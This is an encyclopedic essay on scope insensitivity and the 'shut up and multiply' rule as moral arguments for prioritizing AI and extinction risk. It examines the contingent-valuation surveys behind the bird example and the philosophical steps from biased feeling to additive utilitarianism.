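# Scope insensitivity and "shut up and multiply" as moral arguments in the AI risk community

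## The argument in outline and the people who made it

Scope insensitivity, or scope neglect, is the finding that people's concern, and the money they offer, hardly grows with the number of lives at stake. In the best-known example, researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The groups answered $80, $78 and $88. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning, described this result in a blog post, *Scope Insensitivity* (2007), and argued that anyone who wants to help effectively has to think with the part of the brain that processes the dull zeroes on the page, not only the part that aches for a single bird covered in oil.

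Eight months later he had turned the moral into a rule, "shut up and multiply". Under this rule, someone deciding how to save lives multiplies the number of lives at stake by the probability of saving them and picks the option with the highest result, however the options feel. (The phrase plays on "shut up and calculate", a saying among physicists who prefer to set aside the question of what quantum mechanics means.) The rule has fairly modest implications for a choice between two charities. For human extinction, it gives a number so large that almost every other cause looks small in comparison, and this became one of the reasons people gave for working on the dangers of AI rather than on, say, malaria.

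### Who was involved

Yudkowsky published the bird post at Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human judgement that he shared with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. LessWrong, a community site built around Yudkowsky's writing, followed in 2009. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit he had co-founded in 2000. By this time it was working on how to keep a future AI from doing catastrophic harm. It later shortened its name to the Singularity Institute and then became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to the entry *LessWrong* on RationalWiki, a site often hostile to the whole group. In 2015 MIRI published more than 300 of his posts as an e-book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which is also called the Sequences, according to Wikipedia's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

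The large numbers came from Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute. The two circles overlapped from the start. When Yudkowsky argued in May 2007 that a person who could save two lives should not stop at one, Hanson commented that creating a new life does as much good as saving a person with a whole lifetime ahead. Bostrom linked to his paper on infinities in ethics in the same thread. Hanson may have been partly trying to provoke, but his remark introduced the idea of counting people who do not exist yet, which the argument about extinction relies on heavily.

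Hanson never accepted Yudkowsky's forecast about AI. He, Yudkowsky and colleagues debated it in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI later collected. RationalWiki's entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes Hanson as still unpersuaded in 2014. He found it plausible that machines would one day do nearly all mental tasks better than people, but he did not accept the idea of a "local explosion", in which one machine, built by one project with a tiny share of the world's resources, gets far ahead of everyone else within weeks.

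Another group was the effective altruists, a movement that tries to find out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. The magazine The New Atlantis describes their philosophy as answering "yes" to three questions: whether charity should serve recipients rather than givers, whether more good is better than less, and whether good can be measured. The bird survey suited them well. The moral of Yudkowsky's post, in its current online version, addresses the reader who wants to be "an effective altruist". That wording may be newer than the post, because the text also cites a report dated 2010 and so has been revised since 2007.

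The idea spread quickly among people already inclined to it. On Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, Tomasik (2009), in *Yudkowsky on "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately"*, wrote that in theory a utilitarian should maximize the expected value of donations, regardless of how a donation feels. He also wondered whether it was too much to demand that people with finite empathy shut up and multiply over every last cent. A later LessWrong post, *To what extent does improved rationality lead to effective altruism?*, listed expected-value maximization as one possible route from rationality to effective altruism and pointed to Yudkowsky for it. Well over a hundred posts and comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum link back to the bird post, some from as late as December 2025, including most of LessWrong's welcome threads for new members.

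### The main texts, 2003 to 2014

LessWrong's *Shut Up and Multiply* page collects most of the blog posts, with their dates. Together with Bostrom's papers they make this sequence:

- 2003: Bostrom publishes "Astronomical Waste", on the future lives lost if humanity settles space late or never. He concludes that preventing extinction matters far more than getting there quickly.
- May 2007: Yudkowsky posts "Scope Insensitivity", which LessWrong dates to the 14th, and four days later "One Life Against the World", where he claims a duty to save as many lives as possible.
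- October 2007: He posts "Pascal's Mugging", about tiny probabilities of vast payoffs, and on the 30th "Torture vs. Dust Specks", where he asks whether enough trivial irritations could outweigh fifty years of torture.
- January 2008: "Circular Altruism" (the 22nd) tells the reader to shut up and multiply. "The 'Intuitions' Behind 'Utilitarianism'" (the 28th) is his defence of the rule against a critic.
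- 1 April 2009: In "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately" Yudkowsky advises people to buy their good feelings with one donation and their results with another.
- 9 February 2010: Wei Dai, a regular on the site, posts "Shut Up and Divide?" and runs the reasoning backwards. If a person feels little for billions of strangers, perhaps the feeling for each one should shrink to match.
- March 2013: Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, puts the case for an academic audience in the journal *Global Policy*.
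- October 2014: Nate Soares, who soon afterwards took over as head of MIRI, publishes "On Caring", about acting on large numbers that nobody can feel.

Well before the slogan existed, Peter (2007) agreed with Bostrom's conclusion in a June post on the Bayesian Investor Blog that borrows Bostrom's title, *Astronomical Waste*. He wrote that under most moral views that are neither wholly selfish nor very parochial, giving should go mainly to preventing the extinction of intelligent life. The one exception he saw was if intelligent life already fills most of the universe, because the loss of humanity would then leave far less of it empty. He knew of no good argument that this was likely.

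### Five terms

Willingness to pay is the most money a person says they would give for a stated benefit. Someone who would give at most $80 to save 2,000 birds has a willingness to pay of $80 for those birds. This amount is only an indirect measure of how much the person cares.

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Feeling Moral*, the version of "Circular Altruism" in the e-book, keeps Yudkowsky's example. One option saves 400 people for certain. The other has a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody, so its expected value is 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 0 = 450 lives. By this measure the gamble is better, though Yudkowsky reports that most people choose the certain option.

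Additivity is the claim that equal harms to separate people sum, so that two are exactly twice as bad as one. On this view, a million strangers' broken legs are a million times as bad as one stranger's. Almost everyone agrees that two broken legs are worse than one, but many people reject the further claim that each additional broken leg makes things worse by the same amount, however many there already are.

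Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone's equally. In *Feeling Moral*, Yudkowsky imagines a $700,000 fundraiser that could pay for either one bone marrow transplant or mosquito nets that would keep about 200 children from dying of malaria. A utilitarian would spend the money on the nets.

Yudkowsky calls himself a utilitarian, but he means something narrower than the textbook theory. His critic, Paul Gowder, had charged him with relying on utilitarian intuitions that he never argued for. In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008) Yudkowsky replied with a list of seven things the word might mean and went through them. He accepted four without reservation:

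- A 50% chance of something bad should weigh exactly half as much as the certainty of it.
- Two harmful events are worse than one.
- Two unconnected harms of the same kind, to different people, are exactly twice as bad as one.
- For any two harms, however far apart in size, there is some probability of the greater one so tiny that a person should prefer to run it rather than suffer the lesser one for certain.

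He rejected the claim that virtuous action always amounts to maximizing some utility function. He was unsure how to phrase the claim that good consequences alone make an act right, and he accepted, without much interest, a claim about which actions deserve praise. His remaining position was mostly about arithmetic and left open what makes a life go well. He wanted simplicity when multiplying by quantities and probabilities, but he was happy for the account of a good life to be complicated. For instance, he wanted people rather than unfeeling programs to compose music, so that somebody would have the joy of composing it.

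An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Bostrom describes such risks as threats to "the entire future of humanity". An asteroid large enough to kill everyone is an existential risk. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a horror on an unprecedented scale, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors recovered.

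### The argument in five premises

Nobody in the sequence from 2003 to 2014 wrote the whole argument down as a single numbered proof. Put together from the texts, it runs as follows:

1. The concern that people feel does not grow with the number of lives at stake.
2. This is an error, and concern ought to grow in proportion to the number.
3. Harms to separate people add up, without limit.
4. Outcomes count in proportion to their probability.
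5. Extinction would cost vastly more lives than any other loss, and people can do something to lower its probability.

The conclusion is that lowering the probability of extinction outweighs nearly everything else a person could do with the same money or effort.

About eight billion people are alive. Suppose some work lowers the chance that they all die by one in a million. If we add up lives and weight them by probability, the work saves 8,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000 lives in expectation, which is already more than most charities can hope to save. The argument also counts everyone who might live in the future if humanity survives. Bostrom's estimates of that number are so large that 8,000 is negligible in comparison.

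That conclusion follows from additivity, weighting by probability and the claim about extinction, without the bird surveys. Most people who hear that a one-in-a-million reduction in some remote danger does more good than a hospital think that something has gone wrong, and their reaction is some evidence against the argument. Proponents use the surveys, and the judgement that the feelings they record are mistaken, to discredit that reaction. They reason that if people feel the same about 2,000 birds as about 200,000, nobody should trust feelings to judge a number with fifteen zeroes.

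LessWrong has wavered on how far to take this distrust. The entry on the site's first wiki, *Shut up and multiply*, opened with Yudkowsky's line that "This isn't about your feelings" and allowed that the result of a calculation might be "perhaps even horrifying". The current page, last edited in 2021, is much milder. It reserves the rule for cases where a person can tell that the intuition has probably gone wrong and the calculation has not. Under this version, anyone who can't tell should do the math and then go with their gut. That is sensible advice, but it makes the rule much weaker where the numbers are largest and hardest to check.

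Some people accept some of the premises and reject others. Hanson was willing to count lives that do not exist yet but doubted the story about how AI would come to threaten everyone. Another reader may grant all the facts about extinction but hold that people who never come to exist have lost nothing. As a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky presumably had little objection to counting lives. But in a recorded conversation about existential risk (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014), he said that the right thing to care about was global catastrophic risk, meaning very large disasters whether or not they end humanity. He was not drawn to a special category for the ones that do. He was disagreeing with the fifth premise, which is about how much worse it is to lose everyone than to lose a great many people.

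Others reject the argument at an earlier step. Someone can accept adding up lives but refuse to let a one-in-a-trillion chance decide what to do. Someone else can insist that saving 200,000 birds is much better than saving 2,000 but deny that any number of hiccups is as bad as a violent death. A person who thinks of charity as doing one's share may see nothing wrong with giving the same $80 to a large disaster as to a small one. Even the first premise, which looks factual, depends on treating the dollar amount people name as a measure of their concern.

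## What the willingness-to-pay studies measured

The first premise is that people's concern does not grow with the number of lives at stake. In *Scope Insensitivity*, Yudkowsky supported it with seven results, most of them from contingent valuation surveys. These ask people what they would pay for something nobody buys or sells, such as a clean lake or a living duck, and economists use them when a court or a government needs to put a price on such things. Many of the surveys were meant to test whether the method works. They are a slightly odd source of evidence about moral feeling, and in several of them people responded more to numbers than Yudkowsky's summaries suggest.

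### The bird survey

The bird study is *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, by Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992). In May and June 1991, recruiters stopped shoppers at two malls in and near Atlanta and asked them to fill in a booklet, which took ten to twelve minutes. It described ponds of waste oil where birds landed and died in the Central Flyway, one of the main routes for waterfowl migrating across the United States. Each shopper read only one figure for the number of birds killed each year, either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000, with about 400 shoppers per figure. The researchers had invented a federal rule that would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and they explained that oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. The shoppers then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year in higher prices.

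Of 1,205 shoppers, 855 gave usable answers. The averages were the often-quoted $80, $78 and $88, or 4 cents, 0.39 cents and 0.044 cents per bird. The median was $25 in all three groups, so a small number of very large answers pulled the averages up.

Yudkowsky gives the averages correctly, but the answers varied so much that each average has a margin of error of roughly $15 to $20. The true average for 200,000 birds could be about $35 above the one for 2,000 birds, or a little below it. Strict proportionality would have required an average of $8,000 for 200,000 birds. The survey therefore rules out anything close to proportional payment, but not a modest increase.

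Retellings of the study rarely mention that the booklet gave both the number of deaths and their share of the flyway's 8.5 million waterfowl, which was "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent", depending on the version. Shoppers who went by the percentages would have concluded from any of the three versions that hardly any of the birds were dying.

Some shoppers may have been valuing something other than birds. In trial interviews, several people worried that children might fall into the ponds and answered with that in mind, so Desvousges and colleagues added a line about how remote the ponds were. Many others tried to guess what the wire netting would cost. The researchers added a sentence in bold type to discourage this, but it probably didn't work on everyone. Anyone still estimating that cost had no reason to name a higher figure for 200,000 birds, since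 the number of birds that land in a pond doesn't change the price of covering it.

### Why Exxon paid for it

The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and Exxon hired the team within a couple of weeks. Part of the coming legal fight was about what economists call nonuse or passive-use value, the worth of a place or an animal to people who will never go near it. Also in 1989, a US appeals court ordered polluters to pay for lost passive-use value if it could be measured reliably, according to *Contingent valuation* (Desvousges, Gable and colleagues, 1993). Surveys were the only available way to measure it, so Exxon stood to save a great deal of money if surveys turned out to be unreliable.

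Kevin Boyle, one of the team, later wrote that Exxon did not influence the choice of topics or how the team ran the studies, although everyone knew the results might end up in court. William Desvousges, the lead author, recalled that he had expected the survey to pass "such a simple test" and that the flat answers surprised him. There is no particular reason to doubt either of them, but Exxon's interest as sponsor is relevant because the team blamed the survey method for the results. In their 1993 article, Desvousges and colleagues argued that people have difficulty putting meaningful values on small changes in an animal population, and that contingent valuation was the wrong tool for such losses. Yudkowsky instead took the same numbers as evidence about how people care, and that interpretation became popular on LessWrong.

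The same team had good evidence that the form of a question can affect people's answers more than its content does. When asked whether they would pay $1,000 for a programme, 34% of people said yes, but only 4% gave a figure above $1,000 when the same survey let them name their own maximum.

### Lakes, wilderness and drinking water

The main defence of the surveys was *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997). Richard Carson, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, was not neutral either, as he had led the survey that the State of Alaska commissioned to price the damage from the spill. He reexamined the data behind the best-known claims of insensitivity.

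One of these was a repeat of the bird survey. David Schkade and John Payne, also funded by Exxon, gave the questionnaire to 87 people and had them think aloud as they answered. The averages were $84, $62 and $122, and Schkade and Payne reported no significant difference between them. Carson objected that groups of about 30 people were too small to reliably detect one. When he removed the two largest answers, the averages rose with the number of birds, from $54 to $62 to $88, and a different statistical test also showed payments increasing. Removing inconvenient answers after seeing them is itself a reason for some caution. He also reanalysed the original mall survey and found a small upward slope, but conceded that the survey should probably count as evidence for insensitivity.

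Yudkowsky's second example was that people in Toronto would pay little more to clean up all the polluted lakes in Ontario than to clean up the lakes in one region. It comes from a short telephone survey about paying higher taxes to protect fish stocks, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman presented in 1984. Kahneman showed the results in a graph, and he and Jack Knetsch later wrote that the amount for the whole province was "only slightly higher" than the amount for Muskoka, a small part of it. According to Carson, neither publication contained a statistical test. He read the values off the graph and found that people had offered about 50% more for the whole province, which is a small increase for so many more lakes but larger than "only slightly higher" suggests.

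The wilderness example is less clear. Yudkowsky cites Daniel McFadden and Gregory Leonard for the finding that residents of four western states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas there than to protect one. Carson took very different figures from a paper by Peter Diamond and colleagues in the same Exxon-sponsored volume. The average was $28.54 for a single area, Selway-Bitterroot, and $78.90 for all 57, which is 176% more. Selway-Bitterroot is also one of the largest areas, with about a tenth of the total acreage, so payment nearly tripled for about ten times the land. Diamond and colleagues had treated their data as evidence of insensitivity because they found no significant difference in payment between three single areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres.

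The drinking-water study asked what people would pay to avoid a risk of death. According to Yudkowsky, willingness to pay rose from $3.78 to $15.23 when the risk from chlorinated water increased from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, a factor of about 600. He cites this as an example of insensitivity, but the paper he refers to, *Sequencing and nesting in contingent valuation surveys* (Carson and Mitchell, 1995), reports that its test rejects the idea that people are insensitive to scope. The two descriptions are compatible, because willingness to pay did rise, but only fourfold for a 600-fold increase in risk. The risk figures look suspicious, since 2.43 deaths per 1,000 would be more than a quarter of all deaths in the United States in an ordinary year. This may be due to an error in the units, which would not affect the ratio.

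### Lives, proportions and single victims

The remaining results come from psychologists and mix different effects that are worth distinguishing. According to Yudkowsky, Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene varied the number of lives saved by a factor of ten and found no effect. This result is the plainest example of insensitivity to number and fits the first premise best.

David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues described a health programme that would save 4,500 Rwandan refugees. People supported it far more strongly when the refugees lived in a camp of 11,000 than when they lived in a camp of 250,000. They responded to the proportion saved, which was 41% of one camp and under 2% of the other. The comparison could not show insensitivity to the number of lives saved, because that number was the same in both cases. In a related experiment, people said a cure had to save far more lives to deserve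 funding if the disease killed 290,000 people a year than if it killed 15,000.

The preference for a single identified victim differs from scope insensitivity, because a person who ignores numbers would give the same amount to save one victim as to save several. In 2005 Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported that people gave more to save one sick child, whom they knew by name and photograph, than to save a group of eight. Later work has cast doubt on the wider research on identified victims. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated a classic experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, which compared one identified victim with a set of statistics, and found no support for the effect. Their result doesn't directly test one child against eight, but it is a good reason not to rely heavily on the claim that people always give more to an identified victim than to statistical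 ones.

The three effects call for different corrections, though Yudkowsky's post uses the refugee camps as further evidence of scope insensitivity and ends with the image of one bird soaked in oil. Someone who gives $80 regardless of the number of birds needs to consider the number. Someone who prefers to help the small refugee camp already considers numbers, but divides the number of people helped by the size of the camp for no good reason. Someone who gives more for one named child than for eight could be helped by seeing the other seven as individuals.

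### Three explanations

Yudkowsky mentions a theory called valuation by prototype and takes its central image from *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999). The paper argues that dollar answers in these surveys, like the punitive damages that juries set, express attitudes more than economic preferences. According to the theory, a shopper who reads about the ponds pictures one exhausted bird, unable to get out of the oil, and converts the distress this causes into dollars. Nobody can picture 200,000 birds, so the picture is the same in every version of the survey, and the payment is about the same too. If the theory is right, a more pitiable bird should raise payments a good deal, and a larger number of birds should raise them only a little.

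Another theory is that people are buying moral satisfaction. Kahneman and Knetsch proposed in 1992 that respondents pay for the warm glow of having contributed, which any good cause can provide, and that the amount they will pay depends on who they are and how much money they have. Carson objected that economists do not usually ask why people want something so long as they would really pay for it. He also noted that James Andreoni, from whom Kahneman and Knetsch took the idea of a warm glow, had not claimed that people get one from paying taxes anonymously. The same point applies to the bird study, because respondents would have paid through higher prices, and few people get moral satisfaction from paying more for petrol. However, stating a generous amount in a survey costs nothing and might itself be satisfying.

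These two theories are hard to tell apart by experiment. One reader of *Scope Insensitivity* suggested giving people a fixed sum that must go to charity and asking them how to spend it. They would then have no personal sacrifice to feel good about, so any remaining neglect of the numbers would have to come from something else. Someone replied that both effects are probably at work.

A third explanation concerns how people perceive quantities. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference that a person can notice is a constant fraction of the whole. Someone can easily feel the difference between one kilogram and two, but not between 50 and 51. If perceived size follows the logarithm of the real number, payment should follow something like

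payment = a + b × log₁₀(number),

where *a* and *b* are constants. Every tenfold increase then adds the same amount, *b* dollars, so that going from 2,000 birds to 20,000 adds as much as going from 20,000 to 200,000. This explanation does not predict flat answers. It predicts answers that keep rising, but more and more slowly relative to the numbers.

The idea that people perceive the logarithm of the number at risk also explains the refugee camp result. If everyone in the camp is in danger, the programme cuts the number at risk from 11,000 to 6,500 in the small camp and from 250,000 to 245,500 in the large one. Both reductions save 4,500 people, but the first is about 29 times as large when measured in logarithms. Logarithmic perception cannot explain a preference for one child over eight, because eight is larger than one on any sensible scale. If that result holds up, explaining it requires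 something like the prototype theory, in which a single clear picture stirs more feeling than a crowded one.

### Why payments should not rise in proportion

The amount people offer to save birds reflects how much they mind losing the money as well as how much they care about the birds. Many retellings of the bird study assume instead that a rational person who offers $80 for 2,000 birds should offer $8,000 for 200,000. A reader who commented under *Scope Insensitivity* objected that someone who would pay $100 to save ten swans would, at the same rate, have to pay $1 million to save 100,000, and most people do not have $1 million. Larger payments also mean giving up more. The reader equated $100 with a night out, $1,000 with a piece of furniture or a small vacation, and $10,000 with a car or a year's rent.

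The limit was a real one for the shoppers in Atlanta. Roughly half of those who read about 200,000 birds had a household income below $35,000, so $8,000 a year would have taken nearly a quarter of it or more. Desvousges and colleagues discarded any answer above 25% of a respondent's income as implausible, along with other extreme answers. For much of the sample, then, a strictly proportional answer would have ended up in the bin. (They threw out only 18 answers for this reason, so the rule was not hiding a crowd of generous duck lovers.)

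Value itself can level off for respectable reasons. Someone who wants the Central Flyway to keep plenty of ducks may care little about 200,000 out of 8.5 million, and can hardly care a hundred times less about 2,000. Other people think in terms of a fair share. The swan reader proposed paying $50 towards a very large problem, reasoning that if a tenth of the population did the same, the money would probably be enough.

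The figure of 4 cents per bird is also misleading, because it treats one household as paying for the whole programme. The shoppers were asked about higher prices, which everyone would pay. If each of the more than 90 million households in the United States had agreed to $80 a year, the country would have spent over $7 billion to save 2,000 birds, or more than $3.5 million per bird. At 200,000 birds it would have spent about $40,000 per bird. By this measure, the answer for 2,000 birds is the absurd one. The surveys can show that people's answers are inconsistent with each other, but not which answers are too high or too low.

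Income limits explain why nobody multiplies their payment by a hundred, so payments shouldn't be expected to rise in proportion to the number of birds. But those limits don't explain why payments in the bird survey stayed almost the same regardless of the number. Half of the respondents named $25 or less, and most of them could presumably have paid another $10 for an extra 198,000 birds.

The objection is about a person's own money. A government with a fixed budget, choosing between saving 4,500 lives and saving 9,000, spends the same amount either way. Votes and rankings of programmes are therefore better evidence than dollar amounts of how people value lives.

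### The economists' dispute

In the early 1990s the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing the rules for damage claims after oil spills, asked a panel chaired by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether courts could rely on contingent valuation. The panel's 1993 report mentioned the bird study and listed the faults that would make a survey unreliable, including "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult" (quoted in Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016, *On the adequacy of scope test results*). From then on a serious survey had to pass a scope test, in which researchers ask separate groups about different amounts of damage and check whether the group asked about more damage offers to pay more.

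Carson argued that most surveys pass the scope test. He listed more than 30 studies in which separate groups offered significantly more for the larger good, on subjects from spotted owls to hospital waiting times, and said that only a handful of studies clearly failed. In his view, the studies that failed had small samples or confusing questions, or interviewed people in shopping malls, where they gave the questions little attention. Sometimes respondents didn't believe what the researchers told them. In one survey, people offered less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve 75% of them, probably because they thought nobody would manage to save them all.

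Carson's evidence refutes the claim that people name the same amount whatever the question. People with arthritis offered an average of $5,000 for a treatment, while fishermen in Florida offered 65 cents for a plan that would let them catch more pompano. But a list of significant results is weaker support than it looks, because surveys that find no effect tend to go unpublished. Carson also described a survey on toxic substances in fish that showed no response to scope in its pilot version but did after a rewrite. The new wording may well have fixed a real confusion, but a critic would say that researchers who keep rewriting a questionnaire until it gives the expected result will usually get that result.

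People respond more clearly to the size of a good when they can compare sizes. Carson reports that when researchers ask the same person about several sizes, that person almost always offers different amounts. Critics reply that respondents are only trying to look consistent. Carson answered with a survey about raising the water level of Mono Lake in California in three steps. People valued the first rise highly and the second even more highly, but offered much less for the third, which would have toppled many of the limestone towers for which the lake is famous. They were evidently thinking about the lake, not just adding money for more water. Boyle made a related point in his foreword to the 2010 edition of the bird study, noting that shoppers in an ordinary market can see the alternatives side by side, while each respondent in the bird survey saw only one.

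A study passes a scope test if people will pay significantly more for the larger good, but the test doesn't measure whether the increase is large enough. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) criticized this in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*. They found that the vast majority of studies gave no way to judge the size of the response, and only three did. They preferred an adding-up test. If people would pay $50 to clean up one lake and, once it is clean, another $30 to clean up a second, they should be willing to pay about $80 for both together. This test does not require strict proportionality, since the second lake can be worth less than the first.

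Chapman and colleagues, who wrote one of the three studies, replied that Desvousges and his co-authors had misread it and that their criticism was therefore invalid. Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, placed the argument in the context of another oil spill, BP's Deepwater Horizon, and noted that the question of how much response to scope is adequate had returned some twenty years after the NOAA panel first raised it. He agreed that the size of a response matters as well as its statistical significance, and preferred to ask whether the response is plausible. The OECD describes contingent valuation as still controversial after thousands of studies, and cites the economist Jerry Hausman, who attacked it in 1994 and called it "hopeless" in 2012.

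### How weak the response is

The surveys are easier to compare if we calculate how much the average payment rises each time the amount at stake doubles. If payments were strictly proportional to that amount, the average would rise by 100%.

| Survey | Increase in what is at stake | Increase in payment | Rise per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, shopping malls (Desvousges and colleagues) | 100 times | 1.1 times | about 1% |
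| Birds, thinking aloud (Schkade and Payne, from Carson) | 100 times | 1.4 times | about 6% |
| Drinking-water risk (figures from *Scope Insensitivity*) | 600 times | 4 times | about 16% |
| Wilderness, by acreage (Diamond and colleagues, from Carson) | about 10 times | 2.8 times | about 36% |

These are rough figures from a few surveys about very different things, and the second row comes from fewer than 60 people. Still, all four are far below 100%, and limited income is unlikely to explain the whole gap when the payments are this small. People usually offer more when more is at stake, but the increase is much less than proportional. The famous shopping-mall survey is an extreme case.

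## From a bias in feeling to a rule about numbers

Even if people's concern grows much more slowly than the number of lives at stake, it might still be the right amount of concern. A survey can show that people offer about $80 whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds are drowning, but the claim that they ought to offer more, or care more, is a moral one that needs its own argument. Yudkowsky made such an argument in stages between May 2007 and January 2008, and it became more demanding over time.

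### From advice to duty

*Scope Insensitivity* concludes that if people want to be effective altruists, they have to pay attention to the zeroes in a number. This advice is for readers who already want to help as many others as possible. It is uncontroversial in the same way as advising someone who wants to save money to look at prices.

Four days later, in "One Life Against the World", Yudkowsky dropped the "if" and wrote that people have a duty to save as many lives as they can. Anyone who knowingly saves one life when they could have saved two, he wrote, has damned themselves "as thoroughly as any murderer". The essay begins with a time he turned a stranger's life around with an anonymous blog comment. His euphoria lasted into the night and felt as good as a major scientific insight. He concluded that saving one person probably feels just as good as saving the whole world, so people can't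 judge from the feeling which of the two they have done.

Yudkowsky's main example is about two deaf children asleep on a railway track. A man pulls one of them clear, then stands sipping a Diet Pepsi as the train bears down on the other. He explains that he has already done one unimaginably good deed, so he has no reason to do another. Yudkowsky was answering people who think that one rescue fulfils the duty to save lives, or that a single life is already too valuable for a second to make much difference. The example works well against them because it shows that the second child still counts. But saving that child would take the man only a few seconds, so even someone who thought the second rescue worth a tenth of the first would condemn him. The example therefore can't show how much the second child counts.

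Readers noticed how far the duty extended. One asked whether everyone in a rich country who could save lives by giving up luxuries was a murderer too, and someone answered yes, but without the social condemnation. Yudkowsky added a note crediting Stuart Armstrong with the related point that anyone who looks down on a philanthropist for saving lives inefficiently should look down even more on people who could pay to save lives and don't.

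Yudkowsky introduced the slogan in "Circular Altruism" in January 2008. Discussing a choice between saving 400 people for certain and gambling on saving 500, he told readers uncomfortable with the gamble that their discomfort weighed less than a feather when a life was at stake, and that they should "just shut up and multiply". The calculation assumes, as he noted in brackets, that lives saved don't diminish in marginal utility, meaning that the five-hundredth life saved is worth as much as the first. He didn't argue for this there, although it is the claim that someone who cares less and less about each additional life would dispute.

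Yudkowsky did have a good explanation of why multiplying lives offends people. Psychologists distinguish sacred values, such as human life, from ordinary ones, such as money, and find that people become indignant when asked to trade one for the other. He told a story, without a source to hand, about researchers who worked out a project's cost per life saved and recommended the project to a government agency. The agency rejected their report on the grounds that nobody can put a dollar value on human life, and then decided against the project.

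The physicists' saying behind the slogan was about two decades older. In *Could Feynman Have Said This?*, Mermin (2004) recalled using "Shut up and calculate!" in a 1989 column to sum up the Copenhagen interpretation, a standard way of understanding quantum mechanics. Yudkowsky changed the verb to "multiply", which some newcomers to LessWrong took as advice to have children. The change also altered the meaning, because a calculation can give any answer. One commenter argued that someone could follow the slogan and still value each additional life less than the one before, as long as they worked this out instead of relying on intuition. Another replied that "multiply" suggests that a hundred lives are worth exactly a hundred times as much as one. Yudkowsky's next post made clear that he meant this stricter version.

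### The seven theses

That post was *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, his reply to Paul Gowder's complaint about intuitions. Yudkowsky wanted to use the intuitions that survive reflection to correct the ones that don't. He wrote that a person who deleted all their intuitions would be left as a rock, and that one who kept only intuitions about particular cases, and never built on the more general ones, would be a "grunting caveperson running in circles".

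Here are all seven of the claims that he thought Gowder might mean by "utilitarianism", numbered in the order he listed them.

| | Possible meaning of utilitarianism | Yudkowsky's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good consequences alone make an act right | Unsure about the phrasing |
| 2 | An act deserves praise if the person could justifiably expect good consequences | True, he guesses, but people shouldn't worry about praise |
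| 3 | Outcomes count in proportion to their probability | Accepts |
| 4 | Virtuous acts always maximize expected utility under some utility function | Does not accept |
| 5 | Two harmful events are worse than one | Accepts |
| 6 | Two unconnected, equal harms to different people are exactly twice as bad as one | Accepts |
| 7 | For any two harms, some tiny chance of the greater is preferable to the certainty of the lesser | Accepts |

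Claim 5 is only that saving more lives is better. Claim 6 is additivity, which means that value rises in strict proportion to the number of lives, and the argument about extinction depends on it. Yudkowsky gave three reasons for multiplying, and they don't all support the same claim.

### Eight children are worth more than one

He began with the experiment in which people gave more to save one sick child than to save a group of eight, and concluded that the donors' brains had failed to multiply by eight. He rejected the view, which some might consider a deep moral truth, that each child's good fortune counts for less when other children are fortunate too. The world already has more than a billion other children, he argued, so it would be very strange if one more happy child made it better and another seven made it worse.

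If the experimental result is sound, it's hard to disagree that something had gone wrong. But the example supports only the small correction that saving more children is better, and leaves open how much better. Someone who thinks saving eight children is three times as good as saving one also rejects the donors' ranking, as does someone who thinks it is a hundred times as good.

Yudkowsky would probably have said that the rate was obvious once people stopped trusting their first impressions. He distinguished questions about where to go from questions about how to get there, thought people's intuitions were much worse on the second kind, and treated scope insensitivity as a mistake of that kind. That is fair if everyone already wants to save as many lives as possible and chooses the wrong way to do it. But how much better it is to save 200,000 birds than 2,000 looks like a question about where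 to go. Someone who mainly wants the birds to survive as a population has a different goal from someone who wants to save each bird, and counting more carefully won't resolve that difference.

### Fifty thousand lives or five times five thousand

Suppose a donor has $100 and can either give $20 to each of five efforts that save 5,000 lives apiece or give all of it to a single effort that saves 50,000. The five efforts together save only 25,000 lives. Anyone who prefers saving 50,000 people to saving 25,000 must therefore prefer the single effort, however satisfying it is to do five good deeds.

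This rules out a habit that many donors probably have. Such a donor might score each good deed separately, with satisfaction that grows with the square root of the number of lives saved. The five small efforts earn 5 × √5,000, or about 354 points, while the large one earns √50,000, or about 224. The donor would choose the five efforts and leave 25,000 more people to die. To avoid this, the donor has to score the total rather than each deed. The five efforts then earn √25,000, or about 158 points, and the large one still earns 224.

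But the donor can still use square roots, because any score that rises with the total number of lives will pick the larger total. This consideration therefore also supports only "more is better". When one reader put Yudkowsky's position down to a liking for mathematical proportion, someone who appears to be Yudkowsky replied that he just liked saving as many lives as possible, and that any other way of deciding would save fewer. That is true when the resources are fixed and the outcomes are certain. But someone weighing lives against a different good, or a small chance of saving many against a good chance of saving a few, also needs to know how much more the larger total is worth.

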